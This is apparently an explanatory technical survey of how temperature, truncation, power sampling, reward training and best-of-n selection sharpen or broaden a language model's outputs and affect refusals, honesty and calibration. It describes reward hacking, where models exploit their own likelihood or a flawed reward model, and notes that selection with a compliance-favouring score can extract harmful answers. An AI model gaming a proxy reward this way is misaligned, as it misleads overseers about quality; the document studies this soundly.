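# Sharpening and broadening a language model's output distribution: effects on aligned behaviour

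## What it means to sharpen or broaden a model's output distribution

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and a program then draws one of them. If the prompt asks for the capital of France, nearly all the probability is on a few ways of writing "Paris". If it asks for a poem, the probability is spread across a vast number of texts. Developers can change this distribution. Sharpening is any change that concentrates probability on fewer responses to a given prompt, and broadening is any change that spreads it over more.

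Some methods act while the model is answering. Developers can lower the sampling temperature, or draw several responses and keep the one that scores best (best-of-n selection). Other methods act during training, through terms in the training objective that keep the model near its starting point or reward variety, or through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. All of these methods can affect aligned behaviour, which means roughly that the model does what its developers and users can reasonably want. For example, it declines to help with a crime and answers an ordinary medical question, however the person phrases the request. Sharpening is appealing because it could make refusals of dangerous requests more consistent. If a model refuses such a request nine times in ten, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. Sharpening lowers that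 chance only if it shifts probability towards refusing.

### From token scores to a policy

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws the token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36.

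A policy is a model viewed as a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The term comes from reinforcement learning, which trains systems by scoring what they do. *Definitions*, the glossary of the RLHF Book, a textbook on training models from human feedback, uses it the same way for language models. In *Course Prereqs*, Lambert distinguishes a model's distribution from the procedure that samples from it. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token. Temperature sampling divides every token's score by a number T before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A T below 1 sharpens the distribution by widening the gaps between scores, and a T above 1 broadens it by narrowing them. Users see only the combined result of the model and the sampling procedure, so the same weights run at two temperatures amount to two policies.

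### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is defined as H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible outcomes, and is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If a model can only refuse or comply, its entropy is 1 bit when both are equally likely, 0.47 bits when it refuses 90% of the time, and zero when it always refuses.

How sharp or broad an output distribution is depends on what counts as an outcome. If a model always refuses a request but picks evenly among a hundred wordings of the refusal, its entropy is 6.6 bits over texts and zero over decisions to refuse or comply.

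KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For a policy P and a reference model Q, the model from which sampling or training starts, it is Σ P log(P/Q). If the reference refuses half the time and the policy 90% of the time, the policy's divergence from the reference is 0.53 bits. With the two distributions exchanged, it is 0.74 bits. The gap can be much larger. Greedy decoding from a reference that refuses 90% of the time gives a policy that always refuses. Its divergence from the reference is only 0.15 bits, but the reverse divergence is infinite because the policy assigns zero probability to the non-refusals that the reference produces 10% of the time.

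Entropy and KL divergence don't measure whether a model's behaviour is good or bad. A policy that refuses 90% of the time and one that complies 90% of the time have the same entropy, and both have a KL divergence of 0.53 bits from a reference policy that refuses and complies equally often.

### Towards what does the probability move?

The word "sharpening" covers at least three operations in the research literature, and results about one often do duty for another.

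In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) used "sharpening" in a narrow sense, to mean tilting a model towards the responses in which it is most confident. They reasoned that models are often better at checking answers than at producing them, so a model's own score might pick out good answers that it seldom generates. The simplest such score is the log-probability of the whole response. A natural target for this kind of sharpening is the power distribution, which is obtained by raising the probability of each whole response to a power α above 1 and rescaling so that the total is 1.

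Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, proved exactly when sharpening improves answers. On any one prompt, the rate at which average quality changes as α rises equals the covariance, under the sharpened distribution, between a response's quality and its log-probability. A little more sharpening therefore raises average quality if better responses tend to be likelier on that prompt, and lowers it if they tend to be less likely. When they scored answers to 500 maths problems with synthetic rewards, some of which rose with the model's log-probability and some of which fell, the gain from sharpening grew roughly in line with the covariance.

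Reinforcement learning moves probability towards responses that earn a high reward. The trainer usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for KL divergence from the reference model. The ideal solution multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. Suppose the reference refuses a harmful request with probability 0.4, refusing earns a reward of 1, complying earns 0, and β is 0.5. The probability of refusal then rises to 0.83. If the reward wrongly favoured compliance by the same amount, it would fall to 0.08. Squaring the reference probabilities and rescaling, with no reward, would lower it to 0.31.

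Reward training can broaden the distribution at first. When the reference model refuses only 10% of the time, the same correct reward raises the refusal rate to 45% and more than doubles the entropy. Entropy rises because a model that puts most of its probability on the wrong response has to pass through a near-even split before it can put most of it on the right one.

The two operations are easy to confuse because they share the same algebra. If the reward is the model's own log-probability, the solution is exactly the power distribution, with α = 1 + 1/β. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, used this to run both through the same training procedure on maths problems, changing only the reward. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model rewarded for correct answers finished at 66.9% on a standard maths test. When rewarded for its own likelihood, it reached 63.5%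 at its best checkpoint and then collapsed to 19.6%. In a larger model that they tracked in detail, the likelihood objective kept improving while accuracy fell, so the optimiser was working. Each added token can only lower a response's probability, so the most likely responses are short. With response length fixed, the Qwen model ended at 60.0%.

Favouring likely outputs still helped in some of these experiments. Methods that sharpen only when the model answers beat ordinary sampling on the easier tests with the three-billion-parameter models, but did worse than ordinary sampling on competition problems with the larger one. The reward in this comparison was correctness in maths, which a program can check. A reward that only approximates what people want could have a much smaller advantage.

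Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's responses or token probabilities, so the target is the teacher's distribution, whatever its shape. If the teacher refuses a request 90% of the time, copying it sharpens a student that refuses 50% of the time and broadens one that refuses 99% of the time. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and the teacher scores them. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary and on-policy distillation as sharing the same target but differing in the direction of the KL divergence they minimise.

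In the same work, Huang and colleagues considered a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, with no reward to favour one over another. Nothing in this process pushes the model to change on average, but they proved that, under a condition on the curvature of the entropy, its expected entropy still falls because sampling noise accumulates from one round to the next. This case is hard to classify because probability concentrates without moving towards any particular output.

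### Repeated samples and reworded requests

A developer can use the entropy on a single prompt to predict whether repeated samples will agree, but not whether the model will treat a reworded request the same way. A model can have low entropy on every wording of a request and still respond differently from one wording to the next.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, give a harmless example. They asked the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to recommend doctors, nursing homes and other local services in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas, using nine wordings and asking each three times. The model never refused to list a few well-regarded options. When asked whom it would pick for a family member or trust most, it refused 64–84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes. Its overall refusal rate for doctors was 31%. Ibrahim and Zaki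 found that wording accounted for almost all of the variation, although the overall rate alone would also fit a model that refused at random with the same probability for every wording. Lowering the temperature would not obviously help, since it would tend to push the refusal rate for the often-refused wordings towards 100% and leave the rate for the list wording unchanged.

Open-ended writing seems less sensitive to rewording than refusal decisions are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how alike language models' answers are, gave 42 models 30 queries and their paraphrases, then scored how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity was 0.821 among answers to the same prompt and 0.781 between answers to a prompt and answers to its paraphrases, so rewording made only a small difference. A small change in wording can matter much more for refusals, perhaps because a refusal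 decision involves a threshold and writing a poem does not.

How much of the variation in a model's answers comes from the prompt and how much from repeated sampling also depends on the measure. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) estimates both shares for creative answers. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in answer quality, and repeated sampling from the same model for 11%. For fluency, which in creativity research means the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% and repeated sampling for 34%. An evaluator who draws one sample per prompt cannot tell these two sources apart.

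### A refusal decision on two prompts

A small calculation shows how the two kinds of variation interact. Treat the decision to refuse as a single choice, with refusal probability p at temperature 1. At temperature T the probability becomes

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

Suppose a test set has two prompts, one with p = 0.9 and the other with p = 0.4. The last column of the table shows the chance that two samples for the same prompt contain the same decision, averaged over the prompts.

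| Sampling | Refusal, first prompt | Refusal, second prompt | Average refusal | Agreement between samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| T = 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

Greedy decoding makes every decision repeatable and reduces the average refusal rate from 0.65 to 0.5. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 barely changes the average, so a developer who tracked only the average would miss that the refusal rates for the two prompts had moved further apart.

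Suppose a model either refuses or complies, and at temperature 1 it refuses one prompt with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.4. Greedy decoding always refuses the first and always complies with the second. Whether this is an improvement depends on the prompts. If both are harmful requests, the expected share of correct decisions falls from 0.65 to 0.5. If the second is an innocent question that merely sounds alarming, the share rises from 0.75 to 1. If the prompts are two wordings of one request, greedy decoding widens the gap in refusal rates from 0.5 to 1, whereas raising the temperature to 2 would narrow it to 0.3.

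Sharpening makes the majority behaviour on each prompt more frequent, whether or not that behaviour is the aligned one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this for majority voting, where a program draws many answers and adopts the most common one. With two possible answers, extra votes move the chance of error towards zero on prompts where the model is right more than half the time, and towards one where it is right less than half the time. On the second prompt above, if refusal is correct, their bound implies that a vote among 101 samples is wrong at least 87% of the time, compared with 60% for a single sample. Telling a decisive wrong majority from a decisive right one takes information from outside the model's own samples.

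In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) trained five small models to agree with their own majority answers on a mixture of maths problems and harmful requests. One model's rate of harmful answers fell from 36% to 2% on a set of requests that it already mostly refused, and rose from 82% to 94% on a set that it mostly answered. They conclude that such training reinforces whichever behaviour dominates, but another model's rate of harmful answers on one set fell from 74% to zero.

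Khattar and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the lopsidedness. The vote compared the last token of each response, and refusals tend to end alike while harmful answers end in many different ways, so refusals can win the vote without being more common. The same thing can happen when sharpening whole responses. Suppose a stock refusal has probability 0.3 and ten different compliant answers have 0.07 each. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling raises refusal to 0.65, even though compliance started at 0.7. But if the first token determines whether the model refuses, token-by-token sampling at T = 0.5 lowers refusal to 0.16. The effect of sharpening therefore depends on which units the method compares. The two-prompt example avoids this difficulty only because it allows a single choice.

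### Four outcomes

Changing the spread of a model's outputs can affect several aspects of aligned behaviour, and a change that improves one may not improve another. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its proxy reward, the score developers actually optimise, without raising its true reward, the quality the score is meant to represent, or even while lowering it. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, so a well-calibrated model is wrong about a tenth of the time when it is 90% confident. Refusal consistency is how often repeated samples for one prompt agree on whether to refuse. Greedy decoding makes this agreement perfect in the example above, but it does not help when the model misjudges the prompt. Robustness across inputs is whether good behaviour survives rewording, translation or an unfamiliar setting. Researchers have measured a narrower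 range of answers in aligned models, but this does not show whether the models' good behaviour is robust.

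## Temperature and sampling from the model's likeliest answers

Temperature acts on one token at a time. Dividing every score by T raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. If one token is three times as likely as another at T = 1, it is nine times as likely at T = 0.5, 81 times as likely at T = 0.25 and only 1.7 times as likely at T = 2. The tokens' ranking never changes, so developers can also use temperature to correct overconfident probabilities without altering the model's top answer.

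Raising the temperature also makes nonsense more likely. A model's vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, and at most points in a text nearly all of them would make no sense. If one sensible token has probability 0.9 and 10,000 senseless ones share the remaining 0.1 equally, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the sensible token's probability to 0.03.

Truncation methods discard unlikely tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's, so the cutoff is higher when the model is more confident in its top token. In the example, applying T = 2 and then top-p at 0.9 would keep nearly 9,000 of the senseless tokens. Min-p at 0.1 would drop all of them, because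 each is only 1/300 as likely as the sensible token.

Truncation used alone is a drastic form of sharpening. If a model opens with a refusal token 98% of the time and a compliance token 2% of the time, min-p at 0.1 removes the compliance token, so the model always opens with a refusal. If the probabilities are reversed, min-p removes the refusal token instead.

### Which interfaces let a caller set temperature

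Anyone who runs an open-weight model can set all of these parameters, but callers of some leading commercial models no longer can. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k from their requests because some values return an error. Claude Opus 5 has the same restriction. On Amazon's cloud, callers of Claude Fable 5 must leave temperature at 1.0 or unset and keep top-p at 0.99 or above, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page. In late 2025, Anthropic still let callers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set either temperature or top-p, though not both.

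The evidence for OpenAI's models is weaker because it comes from developers' forum posts. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer tried to set GPT-5 nano's temperature to 0.1 and got an error saying that only the default of 1 would work. In *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, another developer says that more of the company's reasoning models now accept temperature and top-p if the caller switches reasoning off. Google's documentation is more permissive, at least for an older model. A sample request in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets the temperature of Gemini 2.5 Flash to zero.

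A result about temperature may concern a setting that users of a given commercial model can't change, but they can still draw several responses and choose among them.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole responses

Sampling at a temperature of 1/α raises each next-token probability to the power α, while the power distribution raises the probability of each whole response to the power α. Karan and Du (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two are different, although people often treat them as the same. To weigh a candidate token, low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of all the responses that could follow from it and then raises the sum to the power α, whereas the power distribution raises each response's probability to that power before adding. The power distribution therefore penalises a token whose probability is spread over many continuations.

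In an invented example, the first token begins a compliant response with probability 0.6 or a refusal with probability 0.4. Compliance has ten equally likely wordings, each with probability 0.06, while refusal has only one, with probability 0.4. Token-level sharpening with an exponent of 2 weights compliance by 0.6² and refusal by 0.4², which raises the probability of compliance to 0.69. Whole-response sharpening with the same exponent weights compliance by 10 × 0.06² and refusal by 0.4², which raises the probability of refusal to 0.82.

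| Exponent | Compliance, token-level sharpening | Compliance, whole-response sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.005 |

Tomihari and Sato showed that going from token-level to whole-response sharpening with exponent α multiplies the odds of any token a against any token b by exp((1 − α)(H(a) − H(b))). Here H is the Rényi entropy of the text that follows each token, a generalisation of ordinary entropy, taken at order α. If compliance has ten equally likely wordings and refusal has only one, their Rényi entropies are log 10 and zero, so with α = 2 the odds of compliance shrink by a factor of ten.

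The factor has no upper limit. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a second paper called *Reasoning with Sampling*, note that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for responses of two tokens. Suppose a model complies 99% of the time, in a million equally likely wordings, and gives one fixed refusal the other 1% of the time. With an exponent of 2, token-level sharpening makes it comply 99.99% of the time, but whole-response sharpening makes it refuse 99% of the time. If the harmful answer had the fixed wording and the refusals varied, whole-response sharpening would favour the harmful answer.

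In December 2024, Huang, Block and colleagues proposed a formal definition of sharpening that also applies to whole responses. As Tomihari and Sato restate it, a new policy is (ε, δ)-sharpened relative to an old one if, on at least a share 1 − ε of prompts, it gives probability 1 − δ or more to the response (or tied responses) that the old policy finds likeliest. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the new policy must put at least 90% of its probability on the old policy's likeliest response for at least 95% of prompts. Greedy decoding can fail this test completely. In the ten-wordings example, the likeliest whole response is the refusal, but greedy decoding picks the compliance token and produces a response with probability 0.06.

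### Sampling from the power distribution

A program can't draw from the power distribution directly, because the rescaling needs a sum over every possible response. Karan and Du got round this with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that make repeated random changes to a sample until it follows the desired distribution. Their version builds a response in blocks of 192 tokens. After each new block, the program picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything from there at a low temperature. It then keeps the new version with probability

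min(1, (p(new)/p(old))^α × q(old)/q(new)),

where p is the model's ordinary probability and q is the probability of producing that version by such a rewrite. Only ratios appear, so the impossible sum cancels. The program does this ten times per block. With enough repetitions the responses would follow the power distribution exactly.

The method doesn't require training or checking answers, but by their estimate it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. It also has to restart the model partway through a response, which callers of Claude Fable 5.2 couldn't do because Anthropic rejects requests that supply the beginning of the model's answer.

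Karan and Du used an exponent of 4 on three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. They compared this with training on maths problems using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
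|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, code | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, maths | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, code | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling comes within four points of reinforcement learning on maths for the Qwen models and beats it on code. Its largest win is partly due to GRPO making the Phi model worse at code than it was before training. Low temperature, which needs no extra compute, also delivers most of the improvement, including between 62% and 77% of the gain from power sampling on maths.

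Power sampling kept more variety than reinforcement learning with GRPO did. Karan and Du drew many responses per maths problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and counted a problem as solved if any response was right. On this measure, power sampling did better than GRPO and ended level with the original model. GRPO's responses clustered tightly at the highest likelihoods.

Zhou and colleagues improved the sampler by changing where rewriting starts. A random position is usually in the middle of a routine calculation, so rewriting from there changes details but not the overall approach. They instead started at points where the entropy of the next token jumps, which tend to be where the model selects an approach. On maths problems, 63% of rewrites from positions with large jumps gave distinct final answers, against 47% from positions with small jumps. With Qwen2.5-7B, the new sampler solved 71.9% of MATH500,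 compared with 67.4% for random positions and 62.3% for low-temperature sampling.

### Does the power distribution itself matter?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) that these samplers never reach their target distribution. At high exponents, Karan and Du's procedure behaved like a hill climber, accepting a rewrite mainly when it was more likely than the current text. An alternative method extends 64 partial responses in parallel and copies the promising ones, but the 64 it ended with had only six distinct beginnings.

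If the samplers are only searching for likely text, a cruder search should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues tested one that generates 16 responses at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and duplicates them. With Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 70.0% of MATH500, compared with 70.6% for the parallel sampler and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling alone.

They then trained models to match the power distribution with an exponent of 4, which avoids the sampling problem. The results were noisy and depended on the model:

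- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 78.4% on maths, against 75.4% at low temperature. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it reached 41.0% against 35.1%.
- Phi-3.5-mini-instruct reached 43.6% on maths, which was above low temperature (41.7%) but below the parallel sampler (46.6%). It gained nothing on science questions.
- Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no instruction training, collapsed into very short responses, and they report no score for it.

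Talwar and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from selecting likely responses rather than from matching the power distribution. Most of their numbers fit this, but their best scores on both tests came from the trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so matching the distribution sometimes does help. Zhou and colleagues also report evidence against that conclusion. They compared their sampler with best-of-n selection, which had the same token budget and picked the likeliest finished response. Their sampler scored higher in five of six comparisons against the low-temperature version. The two results are compatible because choosing among finished responses works less well than the periodic copying that Talwar and colleagues used, at least for Qwen2.5-7B on maths.

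All three groups tested Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500. Their scores for ordinary sampling range from 35.9% to 49.8%, but their low-temperature scores all lie between 62.3% and 63.1%. Reported gains over ordinary sampling therefore depend heavily on the test set-up, and gains over low-temperature sampling are a more reliable measure. The samplers aimed at the power distribution score roughly five to ten points higher than low-temperature sampling.

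A similar collapse explains why Qwen2.5-3B scored 19.6% on MATH500 when Mittal and colleagues trained it on its own likelihood, against 66.9% with the task reward. The task reward still led by 65.8% to 60.0% when they removed the advantage of short responses, so length explains only part of the gap. The difference was similar for Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 45.5% at its best checkpoint when trained on likelihood and 50.7% with the task reward. When they trained models towards a mixture of the power distribution and the task reward, giving the task reward more weight improved accuracy and stability. A mild exponent of 1.25 sometimes helped a little on harder problems.

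Karan and Du's method produced longer responses than ordinary sampling on MATH500, averaging 679 tokens against 600. Talwar and colleagues suggest that the samplers avoid shortening responses because they don't converge. If so, the method works partly because it doesn't reach its stated target, and a better optimiser could make the results worse.

### Are likely responses good responses?

The argument for sharpening is that likely responses tend to be good ones. A model has learned from much competent text, and many of its failures are slips, such as an arithmetic error or an unlucky first step that it then follows to the end. If each slip is improbable, concentrating on likely responses removes them. Huang, Block and colleagues describe the gain as computational, since the model's distribution already contains the good response and sharpening reduces the computation needed to find it. On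 this account, a model can improve itself without outside information, but only within the limits of what it already represents.

Results on maths problems support this idea. Tomihari and Sato drew responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four random seeds and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 50.8% to 68.0%. They also trained the model on its own power-sampled answers to 500 other problems. The retrained model scored 64.3% with ordinary sampling and 72.2% at a temperature of 0.25, slightly above the 71.4% that the original model scored with power sampling. Training can therefore give a model much of the benefit of a sampler that uses a lot of compute.

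The same experiments show that power sampling helps only if a model's likelier responses tend to be better. When Tomihari and Sato applied it to a model with random weights, the sampled responses had higher probability under the model, but it still solved no problems.

How likelihood is measured also matters. Talwar and colleagues drew 16 low-temperature responses per problem from Qwen2.5-7B. Keeping the response with the highest average log-probability per token gave 67.2% on MATH500. Selecting by total log-probability, the quantity that defines the power distribution, gave 62.6%, no better than taking a single response at random.

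Log-probability therefore behaves like any other proxy reward. It correlates with correctness across the responses a model normally produces, so moderate selection for high log-probability tends to favour correct answers. But strong optimisation finds responses that score well for another reason, such as being short. The collapse of the Qwen2.5-3B run fits the definition of reward hacking, with the model's own confidence as the proxy.

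### From mathematics to honesty, refusals and character

Maths may be an unusually favourable case. A problem generally has one right answer, and the model's mistakes are spread across many wrong ones, so the right answer can be the most likely single answer even when the model is usually wrong.

On questions that test honesty, sharpening can instead favour the false answer. A popular misconception often has a standard phrasing, while an accurate answer may include qualifications that people word in many ways. Suppose a model repeats a myth in one fixed form with probability 0.5 and gives the truth in five wordings with probability 0.1 each. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the myth's probability to 0.83. For refusals, the ten-wordings example shows that the result can depend on how standardised the refusal is, which has little to do with whether the request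 is harmful. The effect on character is even harder to predict, because many different responses can show curiosity or tact, and the likeliest of them may be the blandest. These arguments rest on arithmetic, and real models may not behave this way.

There is little evidence to settle the matter. The main experiments in these five papers on power sampling and competing methods cover maths, and several add code and science questions. None measures honesty, refusals or character. The closest is Karan and Du's test of general helpfulness, in which GPT-4-turbo compared each model's responses to 805 everyday requests with its own. Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 7.1% to 8.6%, while low temperature cut it to 5.3%. For Phi-3.5-mini, low temperature did slightly better than power sampling. A judge's preference between answers to everyday requests, such as film recommendations, is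 weak evidence of whether a model would admit to a mistake.

When Khattar and colleagues tested majority voting on harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers fell in some cases and rose in others, so the gains in maths may not carry over.

Tomihari and Sato's covariance result implies that a first small step of whole-response sharpening helps on a prompt if, among ordinary samples, better responses tend to have higher log-probability. A developer could check this before sharpening by drawing a few hundred responses to the prompt, grading them for honesty or for a correct refusal, and computing the covariance between grade and log-probability. The log-probability has to be for the same unit that the planned method sharpens, such as the whole response or a single token. In the ten-wordings example, if refusing is correct, the covariance is +0.46 with the log-probability of the whole response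 and −0.10 with that of the first token. The sign applies only to the first small step, because the covariance can change as sharpening proceeds, as it evidently did in the runs that collapsed.

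## Best-of-n selection against an imperfect reward model

Best-of-n selection draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. The score can be the model's own log-probability, but developers more often use a reward model, a separate network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. The method does not change the reference model's weights, but it requires generating n responses for each answer.

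According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, raising n increases the chance of sampling a strong response, but also the chance of sampling one that the reward model overrates by mistake. How far n can safely rise depends largely on how rarely the reference model generates responses that trigger the worst of these errors.

### How far selection moves the policy

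Rank the reference model's responses by score, and let u be the share that score no higher than a given response. When responses are individually rare, best-of-n multiplies that response's probability by about n × u^(n−1). At n = 16, the top response becomes 16 times as likely and a response at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives the KL divergence from the reference model:

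log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. It is 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Each doubling of n adds less than 0.7 nats.

Researchers often quoted this formula as the exact divergence, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. For example, if a model refuses and complies equally often and the score favours refusal, best-of-n refuses with probability 1 − 2^(−n). The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice. It is therefore nearly exact for most long texts, unless the score ignores the differences between them.

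Beirami and colleagues also proved that best-of-n beats a fresh draw from the reference model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% at n = 16. The fresh draw is one of n + 1 draws, so it has at least a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the best. Wins here are judged by the same score used for selection, so a high win rate does not guarantee high true reward.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) bounds the reverse divergence, KL(base model ‖ best-of-n), by n − 1 − log n, which is 12.2 nats at n = 16. Best-of-n selection makes no response more than n times as likely, but it makes low-scoring responses very unlikely.

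Best-of-n selection makes high-scoring responses more likely, whatever the score measures, so someone who wants a harmful answer can choose a score that favours compliance.

### A rare flaw in a growing pool

Suppose that one response in 1,000 contains a flaw that the reward model wrongly scores highly, such as an invented citation, and that responses with this flaw outscore all others. Best-of-n then returns a flawed response whenever the candidates include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n, or 1.6% at n = 16 and 63% at n = 1,000.

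Suppose also that 10% of responses are good, the remaining 89.9% are mediocre, and the reward model ranks good responses above mediocre ones. The table shows the chance that best-of-n returns each kind.

| n | KL bound (nats) | Mediocre | Good | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 65.3% | 34.3% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 18.2% | 80.2% | 1.6% |
| 44 | 2.81 | 0.9% | 94.8% | 4.3% |
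| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.0% | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Good responses are most common at n = 44. Beyond that, few mediocre responses are left to eliminate, and the flawed response takes probability from the good ones. The average proxy reward rises throughout. An ordinary accuracy test might not reveal the problem, because only about 0.2% of randomly chosen pairs include the flawed response.

### Measured curves of true reward

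Human judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then ran best-of-n against each proxy and recorded the gold scores of the selected responses.

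The gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fit up to n = 60,000. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. Since divergence grows with the logarithm of n, the decline can span a wide range of n. By this formula, a gain that peaks at n = 54 would not vanish until n reached about 440,000.

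Larger proxy reward models and more preference data reduced the damage, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using a policy with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion barely changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked. The larger policy started from a higher score and gained less from selection.

Gao and colleagues attribute the shape of the curve to two kinds of error. The first is noise in the proxy. If the proxy equals true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing the response with the highest proxy score partly selects for noise, so true reward still rises, but by less than the proxy score. The second is error on responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, to which they mainly attribute the eventual fall in true reward. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were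 better may reward length well past the point where it helps.

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. They derived an upper limit on the gain in true reward for any policy with a KL divergence of at most K whose knowledge of quality comes from M pairwise comparisons:

σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

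Here σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula comes from treating rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution, where the best of m draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log m). A budget of K allows searching roughly e^K draws, and M comparisons give information about at most 2M responses, so the tighter of these two limits applies.

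They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the evaluation used 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they found the n with the highest gold score and measured how that peak score grew with M. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The √(log M) line explained 98.9% and 97.2% of the variation for the two larger proxies.

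The evidence that gains grow very slowly with data is strong, but the evidence for the exact formula is weaker. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as its square root (99.0%), and slightly better than the square root when the preference labels were noisy. The square root had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. The experiment also doesn't show when K rather than M becomes the limit, which depends on p.

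If the formula holds, the KL budget should grow like log(pM), so n can grow roughly in proportion to the number of preference comparisons. The formula gives an upper bound on what a policy can gain, but it does not describe how quickly true reward falls once n is too large. Both studies also use a gold model in place of people, so neither captures errors that the gold model shares with its proxies.

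### Coverage and the limits of selection

Selection can only return what the reference model writes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, expressed this through coverage, which is how much probability the reference model already gives to good responses. They compare a method with some better policy π* and define the coefficient

C = the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over responses y drawn from π*.

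A high coefficient C means poor coverage. If π* is the reference model restricted to its good responses, C is 10 when those responses make up a tenth of the model's output and 1,000 when they make up a thousandth.

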